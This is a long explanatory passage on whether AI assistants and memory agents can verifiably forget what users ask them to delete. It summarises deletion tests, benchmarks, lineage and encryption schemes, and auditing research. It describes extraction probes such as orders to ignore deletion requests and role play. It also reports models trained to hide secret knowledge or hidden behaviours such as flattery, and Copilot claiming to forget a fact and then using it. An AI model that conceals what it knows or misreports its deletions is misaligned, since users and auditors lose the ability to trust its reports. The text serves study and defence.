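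ChatGPT now rewrites its memory in the background. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a process that combines information from many past chats and revises it as time passes. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A memory written this way may have no single source record that the user could delete.

### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

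In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried to make three widely used assistants forget a fact, and a different copy survived in each.

- **ChatGPT:** The user stated a fact and asked ChatGPT to forget it, but the fact came up again in the next exchange. The original message was still in the chat, and ChatGPT lets users delete whole chats but not single messages.
- **Copilot:** The user removed a fact from the list of saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then referred to it later. The chat history still contained it.
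- **Gemini:** The user said they lived in Paris and asked about rivers, swimming and museums. Gemini lets users delete single messages, so the user deleted the two exchanges that named Paris. Gemini's answers about swimming in the Seine and visiting the Louvre remained. When the user later asked for a job application that named a preferred city, Gemini chose Paris.

The user had told Gemini to use only what was in the chat, and the test took place outside France, so Gemini probably didn't choose Paris because of the user's internet connection. Ohrimenko shows only one conversation per product, which is enough to prove that deletion can fail in these ways but too few to estimate how often it does.

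Ohrimenko also ran a larger test on an agent that kept its whole conversation. The agent received 40 facts about two invented authors, along with facts about others, and then a request to remove each of the 40. With GPT-5-nano, it answered 89% of questions about those facts correctly before the requests and 95% afterwards. Ohrimenko suspects the score rose because the requests repeated the facts shortly before the questions. An agent with no memory, in effect a never-exposed twin, scored 35%, so some of the answers were easy to guess or the grading was lenient.

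OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users have to delete saved memories and chats separately. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. The memory summary that users can read may omit things ChatGPT still draws on, so not finding a secret there isn't good evidence that the secret is gone.

### How often a request to forget works

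*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* tests this more systematically with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 invented conversations, each spread over many sessions, and 135 requests to forget something. Some requests name a single fact, such as a medical examination in December 2024. Others cover all of a user's finances, everything from a certain month, a conclusion the agent could draw from other facts, or an old preference that the user wants to replace. Each request is an ordinary message, and the researchers never use a system's delete function, so the agent has to understand the request and act on it.

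Each conversation also has a control version, in which small talk replaces the request and the agent's confirmation. Everything else is the same. The researchers ask five kinds of question:

- **Retention:** Does the agent know the fact in the control version?
- **Forgetting:** Does it lack the fact after the request?
- **Preservation:** Does it still know unrelated facts?
- **New learning:** Can it learn another fact of the same type?
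- **Attack:** Does it reveal the fact in response to an indirect question, role play, an order to ignore deletion requests, a yes-or-no guess, or a question that combines related facts?

Without the control version, an agent that had never stored the fact would seem to have forgotten it perfectly. In the control version, the memory system LangMem, running on the model Qwen3-32B, recalled only 21.9% of the facts. For the other 78.1%, a reply of "I don't know" after a request to forget would not be evidence of forgetting. BEMULA gives credit for forgetting only if the agent recalled the fact in the control version, and on that basis LangMem scored 14.7%.

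The control received the secret and missed only the request, so comparing against it shows whether the request made a difference. Because the control is not a never-exposed twin, the comparison can't show whether an agent that never had the secret would have guessed it.

No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The table gives the separate scores, in percent, for agents running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

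| Memory system | Knew the fact without a request | Forgot it after the request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 |
| LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 |
| A-MEM | 73.2 | 29.5 | 54.0 | 21.2 |
| SimpleMem | 90.6 | 17.9 | 84.7 | 20.0 |
| Mem0 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 12.6 |
| LightMem | 94.6 | 12.9 | 94.0 | 10.4 |
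| Simple search over stored messages | 72.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 11.8 |

The 1.5% pass rate makes the systems look worse than they are. A request passes only if the agent answers all of its roughly 15 questions correctly. An agent that got each question right 80% of the time would pass only 3.5% of requests if its errors were independent. The attack scores are also hard to interpret. An attack counts as resisted only if it worked in the control version, so some of the missing points come from attacks that failed in both versions. But the forgetting scores are poor even when considered separately.

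They are poor mainly because most of these systems have no way to carry out a request. Only LangMem has a dedicated way to delete memories during a conversation. The researchers had to switch this feature on, and it can delete only the notes that LangMem retrieves at that moment. LightMem revises its memory only between conversations. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result.

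An agent with the whole conversation in its prompt can't delete anything either, so at best it follows an instruction not to use the information. It often applied this instruction too broadly. In 66 of the 81 cases where it failed on an unrelated fact, it replied that it didn't have that information.

Replacing an old fact with a new one worked much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value often survived too, and no system scored above 30.5% against attacks that tried to recover it.

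Simple questions were often the most effective at extracting deleted secrets. Mem0, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, resisted 2.4% of indirect questions and 7.8% of orders to ignore deletion requests.

The benchmark has some weaknesses. One of the three models tested, GPT-5.6-Luna, also wrote the conversations, and another graded the answers. A human checker agreed with 98 of 100 grades, so the grading is probably sound. But real users may not phrase their requests or scatter their secrets the way these invented users do.

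### Secrets that follow from other messages

*MemCut* tests whether the remaining messages still reveal a secret after the agent deletes the right message and every summary and fact made from it. It has 456 secrets in 15 invented conversations, which run for one to three months and average 2,893 messages. Each secret has at least one message that discloses it and about eight others that support it without stating it, none of which is enough to reveal it alone.

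MemCut defines exactly which deletions are sufficient. Let D be the messages that disclose the secret, and let X be everything the agent deletes. A *sufficient set* S is a group of clues that together imply the secret, with none to spare. The agent has forgotten the secret if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

In words, the agent must delete every disclosing message and at least one clue from every sufficient set.

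Suppose the seller's agent disclosed the 74,000-euro figure in one message, and the buyer's agent also has three clues:

- **A:** an email in which the seller says it will accept whatever pays off the loan on the press;
- **B:** a bank letter that puts the loan at 74,000 euros;
- **C:** an insurance form with the same amount.

The sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. If the agent deletes the message and the bank letter, it can still work out the price from the email and the form. If it deletes the message and the email, the loan amount no longer reveals anything about the price. Deleting the message, the letter and the form would also work. The agent doesn't have to delete everything related to the price, but it does have to delete the message and at least one item from each sufficient set. The secrets in MemCut are harder to remove because each has 15.7 sufficient sets on average. Breaking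 all of a secret's sets takes about three deletions on average and never more than five.

MemCut then measures recovery in two ways. *Native recovery* is the share of secrets the agent reveals when it answers a question using its own search. *Residual recovery* is the share the same model reveals when the researchers skip the search and give it every surviving record that came from the clues or the disclosure. Both use a question with four possible answers and the option to decline, and a secret counts as recovered only if the model is right with the answers in both orders. The table shows the results for MemoryBank running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

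| What the agent has deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| The disclosing message and anything made from it | 40.1% | 93.0% |
| Ten more messages, chosen by similarity to the request | 23.0% | 80.9% |
| Ten more messages, chosen by the model instead | 15.8% | 71.7% |

Across five memory designs and four models, 85 to 99% of secrets could still be derived after the first deletion. After ten more deletions chosen by a model, 39 to 76% still could be.

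The first of these ranges follows largely from how the researchers built the conversations. They wrote the clues to imply each secret without the disclosing message, so deleting that message alone could not be enough. The second is more informative, because ten deletions could always have removed enough clues to hide the secret. The model chose from a shortlist of the 20 messages that best matched the request, but the shortlist contained only about half of the clues. In tests on a subset of the secrets, deleting all 20 reduced residual recovery by at most 6.5 points more than deleting the chosen ten. Using a shortlist of 60, with the limit still at ten deletions, reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

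In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that a firm their company hired belongs to the finance chief's wife. The contract, the ownership record, a dinner booking and a staff list together reveal this, but they share few words with the request. A booking at a hotel with the same name as the firm looks more relevant than some of them. With a shortlist of 20, the model found and deleted two clues, but both facts they supported also appeared elsewhere. With a shortlist of 50, it deleted the only two records that showed who the finance chief's wife was, and the remaining records no longer revealed the secret.

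A system that stored only the original messages still had 41 to 46% residual recovery after the model's deletions, so summaries are not the cause. The clues don't come from the deleted message, so even a perfect record of what was derived from it wouldn't lead to them.

People may reasonably disagree about whether this is a failure to forget. By the twin standard it isn't, because a twin that missed only the disclosing message would have the same clues. MemCut's standard is stricter and requires that the fact no longer follow from what the agent keeps. For conclusions of this kind, BEMULA's more lenient standard allows an agent to keep the underlying facts if it stops drawing the conclusion, which amounts to suppression. Someone hiding a conflict of interest from colleagues would probably want MemCut's standard, as would the seller of the press.

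It is also unclear how many real secrets leave such a trail. The researchers gave every secret at least six clues spread across several sessions, and ordinary secrets may have none. Residual recovery is also easier than real snooping, because the researchers pick out the relevant records from thousands of others, while a snoop would have to find them. The deletion methods were simple baselines, so software built for erasure might do better.

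### What a verifier can learn by asking

A verifier that can only ask questions measures something close to native recovery. In the MemoryBank example, the agent failed to reveal 84.2% of the secrets after the last round of deletions. It revealed the other 15.8%, but 71.7% were still derivable, so at least 71.7 − 15.8 = 55.9% of all secrets were derivable but not revealed. This means that when the agent failed to reveal a secret, the secret was still derivable in at least 55.9 / 84.2, or 66%, of cases. The verifier would have put this probability at 72% before asking, so a failed question should have lowered its estimate only slightly.

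Questions were more informative with LightMem, which keeps condensed summaries instead of the original messages. On the same model, the probability was 42% before asking, and the same calculation puts it at no less than about 25% after the agent failed to answer. The summaries combine several clues, which may make it easier for an ordinary question to retrieve them. A verifier who doesn't know how the other agent's memory works can't tell how strongly a failure to answer suggests that the agent has forgotten.

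The gap arises because a deletion request and a later question are both searches, and both can miss a clue that is hard to find. The clue could still turn up in response to a different question, or after the firm installs a better search tool. A verifier should therefore test for the secret in several ways, including by setting tasks that would use it. Gemini revealed Paris while writing a job application, when no one had asked where the user lived. The seller's agent could ask the buyer's agent to draft a budget for the press and see whether it chooses 74,000, although a twin might choose that figure too.

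A question that names the secret can give the agent a new copy of it, just as a request to forget can. BEMULA avoided this by asking each question in a fresh session and not saving the answers. An outside verifier can't count on those conditions, so it should avoid naming the secret.

The seller's agent has an advantage over most verifiers because it knows what it said. It can search its own messages for any that would reveal the price in combination, and ask the firm to delete those too. Asking the firm to delete the whole negotiation would be simpler and would probably remove most of the clues, but it would have achieved little in MemCut, where only 1.8% of the clues came from the same session as the disclosure.

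## Can everything derived from a deleted message be erased?

An agent's software can't easily tell which notes reveal a secret, but it can record what was in the model's context when the model wrote each one. If the message naming the 74,000-euro price was in the context when the model wrote Monday's summary, the software marks the summary as affected, whether or not it mentions a price. Anything the model later writes with that summary in its context is marked too. This rule catches paraphrases and hints that a search for "74,000" would miss. It also catches many notes that have nothing to do with the price, so a system that follows it has to limit how far the marking spreads or rebuild the notes it erases.

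### Deleting every reply that drew on the message

Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that keeps this kind of lineage for a chat. In one example, the user first mentions living in Paris and then sends three more messages. The user's messages have odd numbers and the model's replies have even ones. DeLLM chooses which messages the model sees before each reply:

| Reply | Messages the model saw |
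|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 and 7 |

If the user deletes message 1, DeLLM follows the links and also deletes replies 2, 4 and 8. Reply 6 and the user's other messages stay. A chatbot that showed the model the whole conversation each time would have to delete reply 6 too. Showing only the latest exchange doesn't help, because each reply then depends on the one before it, so all the later replies would still have to be deleted. DeLLM therefore shows the model at most the five earlier messages most similar to the new one.

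In Ohrimenko's test with two invented authors, DeLLM answered 37.5% of questions about the forgotten facts correctly, compared with 95% for the ordinary agent and 35% for an agent with no memory. DeLLM's accuracy on the authors it was meant to remember didn't drop. But its restricted view made it less accurate on questions about long recorded conversations, where it was right 69% of the time, compared with 76% for a model given everything.

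A simpler approach is to delete every message that resembles the request. In a smaller test, this approach had to delete so many messages to match DeLLM's deletion rate that accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep fell from 100% to 25.8%.

DeLLM links replies to the messages they were based on, but it doesn't link the user's messages to each other. If the user separately mentions running along the Seine, that message stays. Ohrimenko's definition also allows the software to mark a message as unavailable to the model instead of erasing it. That may be enough for a user who doesn't want the assistant to bring something up, but not for the seller of the press, because the firm could still read the message in its database.

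### Replaying the session without the secret

Yao and colleagues propose going back to the step before the secret arrived and running the rest of the session again without it. They call this execution-state unlearning. Suppose the session has T steps and the secret arrives at step τ (tau). Everything before step τ is exactly what the never-exposed twin would have done, so the agent can keep it. From step τ onwards, the model was reading a state that contained the secret, so the agent has to recompute

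T − τ + 1 steps

If a session has 40 steps and the secret arrives at step 31, the agent repeats 40 − 31 + 1 = 10 steps. If it arrives at step 2, the agent repeats 39 steps, which is almost as much work as starting again.

Yao and colleagues prove that a method that can only read saved states and run the agent forward cannot guarantee an exact match with the twin in fewer steps. Nobody has saved the twin's later states, so the method has to compute them one by one. The researchers also tried a shortcut that cut only the secret's own numbers out of the cache. The agents still revealed the secret in 13 to 93% of episodes, depending on the test suite, because the model had computed the rest of the cache with the secret in its context. Their actions also differed more from the twin's than if nothing had been deleted.

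The exact match depends on three assumptions. The model's random choices must be fixed, the agent must not have done anything in the outside world that it can't undo, and the later inputs must be the same as they would have been without the secret. The last assumption is reasonable for a web page or a database lookup, but not for a negotiation. After the seller names 74,000, the buyer's offers change, and so do the seller's replies. A replay would feed the agent replies to offers it no longer makes, and some of those replies might hint at the price.

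In the tests, when only the saved memory record was deleted, the agents leaked the secret in 86 to 100% of episodes, exactly as often as when nothing was deleted. After a replay, even the six probes that had worked against every instruction to forget recovered nothing.

Another test checked for influence that never appears in words. A user ruled out one of two similar providers, then revoked that preference and wanted the agent to forget it. The agent later had to choose between the two providers.

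| What the researchers did | How often the agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 100% |
| Removed the source text but kept the agent's notes | 80% |
| Replayed the session | 32% |
| Used a never-exposed twin | 32% |

None of these agents stated the old preference, so a verifier that searched their answers for it would have passed them all. The twin is needed here too, because it avoided the provider 32% of the time for other reasons. The leftover notes therefore account for about 48 of the 80 percentage points.

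A replay is unusually easy to check for someone with full access. When Yao and colleagues used the same random seeds, the replayed agent produced the same text as a freshly restarted one in all 450 runs. An auditor with the session record, the model and the seeds could repeat the replay and compare the results. The seller's agent couldn't do this, because the record contains the buyer's private plans. The record also contains the secret, so someone has to remove it afterwards. A perfect match would show only that the running agent is free of the secret, since the firm could have saved a copy of the earlier state.

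Replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 1,235 for a plain restart and 202 for a restart that reused cached text. Reusing cached text therefore achieved most of the same savings without replay. Replay's remaining advantage came from sessions in which half of the later turns had nothing to do with the secret and the researchers' software had information identifying those turns.

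Replaying months of an agent's activity would take a lot of computation. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead withdraws every affected item from use immediately, rebuilds what it can from the surviving sources, and returns an item to use only after it passes a check. This way, the agent can't act on an old summary while the software is writing a new one. In six existing memory systems, 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items stayed available after a deletion, a correction or a change to the agent's tools. With MemoRepair none did, but this follows directly from the design if the lineage is complete. Saleh and colleagues call deletion with a complete lineage an idealised upper bound, and real records will have gaps.

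Much of the withdrawn material is never restored. After deletions, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the affected derived items in one benchmark and 5.1% in the other, excluding items it marked for outright removal. Trying every possible repair would have restored only slightly more.

### Leftover embeddings and deletion receipts

A lineage can identify every affected item, but the software still has to erase each one from the disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues read 500 deleted embeddings out of ChromaDB's files, and they also turned deleted embeddings back into text. From the embeddings of 98 short biographies of living people, they recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, so they also examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered something correct from nine. With real intensive-care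 notes, the standard inversion tool recovered almost nothing until the researchers trained it on medical text.

Their remedy is to encrypt a user's deleted embeddings and then destroy the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and the inversion tool recovered nothing afterwards. The software also issues what they call a cryptographic proof of the deletion. To produce it, the software hashes the user's identifier, the identifiers of the old and new keys, and the time. The company then signs the hash with its private key.

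The signature shows that the company issued this receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the company destroyed the key, because a company that had kept a copy could sign the same receipt. The time on the receipt comes from the company's own clock. Chakraborttii and colleagues point out that anyone who copied the embeddings before the encryption can still invert them, and that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database can leave it readable in unused parts of the file.

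This kind of receipt is still useful because it commits the company to a specific claim. If the deleted information turns up later, the company can't deny promising to erase it, and a contract can set a penalty for a false receipt.

*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software that verifies a deletion in its main store and in the search indexes it manages, then issues a tamper-evident receipt. It does not check backups or copies on other machines. The software keeps its audit log as a hash chain on the same machine, so someone who controls that machine could rewrite the whole chain without detection unless an outsider has kept one of the earlier hashes.

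Receipts can also go out of date. *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026) studies a type of memory in which only some entries affect the agent's answers at any one time. Software can certify that an entry currently has no effect, but the entry can become active again when the agent stores something new. A verifier should ask whether a certificate covers the memory on only one day or on later days as well.

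Companies sometimes claim more than any receipt could show. Mem0's *how to architect ai memory user data deletion* promises that a deletion request leads to "absolute physical data removal". Ameur and colleagues tested version 2.2.1 of the open-source mem0 software with six messages, two of which contained secrets. After they searched for the related memories and deleted every match, no remaining memory mentioned a secret, but all three secret details were still in the files on disk. Mem0's hosted service may work differently, so this result doesn't refute the promise, but a customer has no obvious way to check it.

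### Destroying one key

Ameur and colleagues' own system, Linera, combines lineage with encryption. It encrypts every stored item, and the key to a derived memory depends on the keys to everything the model saw when it wrote that memory:

key of a message = its own secret number

key of a derived memory = Hash(keys of everything in view, its own secret number)

Suppose the model writes Monday's summary with the seller's price in its context, and on Tuesday writes a bargaining plan with the summary in its context. Once the key to the price message is deleted, nobody can compute the key to the summary, and without that, nobody can compute the key to the plan. The firm doesn't have to find the summary or the plan, because every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including those in last year's backup.

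The firm must also be able to destroy one message's key without losing the others, so Linera computes the secret numbers from a tree. Hashing the number at the top in two different ways gives the two numbers below it, and so on down to one number for each message. With eight messages, the firm needs to store only the top number. To forget message 6, it computes and stores one number that covers messages 1 to 4, one that covers 7 and 8, and one for message 5, then erases the top number. It can still compute the other seven keys, but nobody can run a hash backwards to recover the sixth. Real trees are deeper, and each deletion adds at most 32 stored numbers.

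To test the system, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten very long conversations and had a language model with seven billion weights write the memory. They then had the system forget the messages containing the secrets and played an attacker with every file and all current keys. In one version, the model wrote its notes from whole sessions and also read some earlier notes. In the other, it saw only four turns at a time. The table also shows what happened when Linera forgot a random 1% of turns. The answer scores, out of 100, measure how closely the agent's answers match the correct wording.

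| | Notes from whole sessions | Notes from four turns |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets recovered after ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Secrets recovered with a separate key for each item | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| Secrets recovered with Linera | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| Derived memories lost when Linera forgets 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
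| Answer score after rewriting the lost notes | 27.9 | 31.8 |

Separate keys protect the deleted message but not what the model wrote from it. With whole sessions, the model had copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into its notes, and the notes kept their own keys.

Linera loses so many memories because a memory survives only if every turn behind it survives. If a memory draws on f turns and the firm forgets a random share p of all turns, the probability that the memory survives is about

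(1 − p)^f

With p = 0.01, a memory that draws on four turns survives 96% of the time, and one that draws on 100 turns survives 37%. Notes from whole sessions drew on an average of 182 turns, mostly through earlier notes the model had read.

Short windows seem clearly better here, since the agent also answered questions better with them. Rewriting the lost notes from the surviving messages restored the answers in both versions and took 19 minutes for the whole-session notes. But without lineage, short windows leave a firm slightly worse off, because the model copies more secrets word for word.

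A system can delete less by guessing which items influenced a note. Ameur and colleagues tried this by counting only the three items most similar to each note. With whole sessions, this exposed the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets, but none of the secrets themselves. They conclude that a company using this shortcut shouldn't claim to have erased derived data.

Linera doesn't hide the lineage. An attacker can see that a deleted message existed and how many notes the model made from it, so the system wouldn't meet Garg and colleagues' strict standard of leaving no trace. The software also records only the links it can detect from the prompts. If the agent has a tool that reads its memory by another route, the resulting note won't be linked to the original message and will stay readable after that message is deleted.

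### Models that look up their facts

Another way to make deletion easier is to keep facts out of the weights. Limited-memory language models are trained to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them, so a company can delete a fact by deleting its entry. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether this works by asking each question with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the lookup switched off. The last condition shows what the model can answer from its weights alone.

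Across 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights 0.11% of the time. With the lookup on, it answered correctly in 0.7% of cases with the database released alongside the model, and in 13.6% with small databases that the researchers had filled with related entries. For example, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, along with any entry that stated the same fact under other names. The lookup then returned a remaining entry that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government, and the model answered correctly.

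The model answered about 33% of those questions correctly before the deletions and 13.6% after, so it kept about 40% of its original accuracy. The researchers designed these databases to make deletion hard, so the figure for the released database is probably a better guide to ordinary use. They tested only one model, with 382 million weights, and a larger one might memorise more.

The main benefit for a verifier is that switching off the lookup tests the model separately from the database. If the model can answer only with the lookup on, the verifier knows to search the database. The surviving entries are the kind of problem MemCut measures in agents' memories, and a lineage can't solve it.

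### What no storage scheme reaches

Even a perfect lineage covers only the system that records it. Neither Linera nor replay changes the model's weights, so if the printing firm has trained a model on the negotiation, it also needs machine unlearning. Erasing a message also leaves other messages that disclose the same information. If the seller's agent mentioned 74,000 in two messages and asks the firm to forget one, the other still has its own key, and the notes made from it stay readable. The seller can name both messages, but if a broker also disclosed the figure in a message the seller has never seen, the seller can't name that one.

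Copies that left the system before the deletion request are harder to erase. The purchasing manager still has the email containing the figure, even if a replay produces an agent that would never have sent it. A thief who copied the embeddings last month can still invert them to recover text.

The hardest case is the company that operates the system. Ameur and colleagues argue that a company using Linera can show that no key to the forgotten message exists anywhere, and that this guarantee holds even against the company. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that the attacker never saw the system's secret numbers before the request, and the company had them all along. If it kept a copy of the secret number at the top of the tree, it can still read the price message and every note made from it, while showing a verifier a current set of keys that can't decrypt them.

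Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the secret numbers in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without releasing them. If the numbers never left the module, and attestation showed which program was managing them, a verifier would have a much better reason to believe that the key is gone. The module would also have to reject old backups of its own state, or the firm could use one to restore the numbers. But the buyer's agent had to decrypt the price to bargain with it. Unless the agent was also running in an enclave, the firm could have copied the price at that point without needing the key.

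## How well can an AI agent judge another's forgetting?

The seller's agent is a language model with some software around it, so it can misjudge the other agent's replies or misread a proof. It can question the buyer's agent and decide from the answers whether that agent still has the 74,000-euro figure. It can also weigh evidence that the buyer's firm supplies, such as an attestation from an enclave. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, with mixed results.

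### Choosing the questions

AfterDeleteBench, the benchmark by Saleh and colleagues, separates three roles. The *evaluated model* answers questions from what its memory still contains after a deletion. The *auditor* chooses the questions, sees only the replies, and submits its guess at the secret. The *evaluator* is a program that has the secret and marks the guess.

The secrets are invented codes. A user tells the agent a code, the software copies the conversation into a summary, and the user deletes the original message, but the summary stays. Each agent has a twin that never sees the code and goes through the same steps with a neutral message instead. There are two sets of 200 pairs, one similar to the examples used to develop the auditors and one built from new templates.

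With Qwen2.5-7B as the evaluated model, a single direct question ("What is my" followed by the name of the code) recovered the code in 68% of cases in the first set and 64% in the second. The twin never produced the code, so one correct answer was enough to show a leak. Of the 64 misses in the first set, 50 involved codes whose parts were spread across several records.

The researchers also checked whether the model needed a complete copy of the code. They stored its three parts (a region, a word and a number) separately, with a public rule for joining them. Qwen and two other small models rebuilt the exact code in 62 to 99% of cases, while their twins never did. Without the number, the models could not give the full code but still revealed the region and the word in 66 to 100% of cases. A verifier that looks only for "74,000" could likewise miss a reply revealing that the seller would go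 below 80,000.

The table shows how often different auditors recovered the code from Qwen. Two auditors asked a single question, and the others could each ask up to ten, chosen from the same seven templates.

| Auditor | Similar examples | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| One reworded question | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed script written in advance | 73.5% | 74.5% |
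| Rule that picks the most informative question | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Programs trained by trial and error | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Simpler learning program (a contextual bandit) | 57.5% | 67.0% |
| Language model | 55.0% | 66.0% |

The language model is the closest thing here to an AI agent acting as verifier. It did 13 points worse than the single direct question on the similar examples, and the two did not clearly differ on the new templates. A fixed script did better than the model on both sets.

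This probably reflects the test more than language models in general. Across all the auditors' runs, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question, so there was almost nothing to gain from adapting later questions to earlier replies. The auditor also couldn't write its own questions, and some of the seven templates, such as asking which values of the code can be ruled out, look like poor opening questions. Still, a verifier should probably ask the obvious question before any clever ones.

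### When the verifier misreads the answer

A fault in the first version of the test hid most of two models' leaks. The instructions told each model to put its answer inside a field called "final_prediction", but the scoring program looked for the answer one level up, so it recorded that Mistral and Phi-3 had recovered nothing. When the researchers repeated the test on 200 new examples and kept the full replies, 148 of Mistral's and 150 of Phi-3's contained the code, but both models still scored zero. With instructions that matched the scoring program, it counted 141 and 150. Qwen had scored well from the start mostly because it did not follow the requested format.

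A verifier agent could easily make the same kind of mistake, for example by searching for "74,000" in a reply that gives the price as "74k". To guard against this, the verifier can first ask about something the other agent is supposed to remember. If it can't recognise that answer, then failing to find the supposedly forgotten information is not evidence of forgetting. Saleh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison agent that was allowed to keep the message. Such an agent would have exposed the fault immediately.

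Questions can also strengthen the memory they test. When Qwen could save the code it had just revealed, it repeated the code in a new session in all 76 cases, compared with 64 of 76 when it saved nothing. The other two models showed no consistent effect.

All three models were small, the secrets were artificial codes, and in the main experiment the software put the whole surviving memory into the prompt. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, so the results are most relevant to a careless holder.

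### Questioning an agent that hides what it knows

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave advice that fitted the user's gender. A smaller language model, told what kind of secret it was, then had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

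The best technique was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With it, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. When the auditor asked directly for the secret word, almost nothing helped. The seller's agent only exchanges messages with the buyer's agent, so it couldn't write the start of that agent's replies unless the buyer's firm, or the company that supplies its model, allowed it.

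*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could hold long conversations. The agent examined 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. The agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied pieces of text for the examined model to continue.

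Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested on their own didn't help the investigator. It used them too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One method, which altered the suspect model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. Giving a verifier agent access to another model's internals may therefore help less than tests of the tools alone suggest.

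These figures don't apply directly to forgetting. The investigator was looking for an unknown behaviour, while the seller's agent is looking for a specific, known number. More capable models may be better investigators, but they may also be better at hiding things.

### How agents respond to an attestation

The other task is to weigh evidence. The sealed negotiation in the NDAI design works only if the inventor's agent can tell an enclave from an ordinary server. When language models playing the board game Diplomacy could negotiate in enclaves, they formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park (2026) suspected that the models didn't recognise the protection, which prompted their study, *Security awareness in LLM agents*.

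In their main experiment, the researchers had a buyer's agent ask a seller's agent for the full technical details of an invention. They set up four conditions that differed in what the seller's agent learned about its surroundings. They tested ten models on ten inventions, running each combination five times per condition, for 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

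| What the seller's agent learned | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave, and messages may leak | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave (no evidence given) | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and a checking tool reports success | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, and a checking tool reports failure | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models disclose less, even less than when they were told in their instructions that there was no enclave. A successful check raised disclosure by an average of only 0.023 over the bare claim, but individual models changed much more. Seven disclosed more and three disclosed less, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rising from 0.237 to 0.640 and GPT-4o falling from 0.750 to 0.219.

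Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because there was no enclave for the models to verify. The checking tool only returned a few lines saying whether the attestation was valid, so the experiment measured how far each model trusted the tool's report.

Disclosure is also only a proxy for trust. An agent may believe it is in an enclave and still hold back details to get a better price. GPT-5.2 scored 0.587 even when its instructions warned that messages might leak, so some models disclose more by default. The tool may also have affected replies in ways unrelated to trust. After a successful check, at least half of GPT-4o's replies disclosed nothing, possibly because the extra step changed the kind of reply it wrote.

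The researchers describe the rise from 0.303 to 0.445 as a sign that models are partly gullible. That seems a little harsh, since the claim appeared in the agent's own instructions. These normally come from the party the agent represents, and it has to believe most of what that party tells it. The same claim from the buyer's agent might have had less effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

But if agents do respond to the other side's claims in this way, a dishonest firm has little reason to use a real enclave. It could make the claim without an attestation, get nearly as much information as with a successful one, and avoid the risk of a failed one. The seller's agent should therefore treat a missing attestation like a failed one.

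### What to leave to ordinary software

Checking a signature is a calculation with one right answer, and a short program can do it quickly. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used software to check real attestations from Amazon's enclaves. Each check took about 5 milliseconds, and the software caught all 210 simulated attacks, in which the researchers had altered the program, the attestation or the agent's reply.

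A language model is badly suited to this work. Its answer can vary from one attempt to the next, and an attacker can influence it by planting text, as Gopalakrishna (2026) notes in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*. Gopalakrishna's system therefore verifies proofs without a language model. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to attest to each other, also leaves the exchange to the software that runs the agents or to a separate service.

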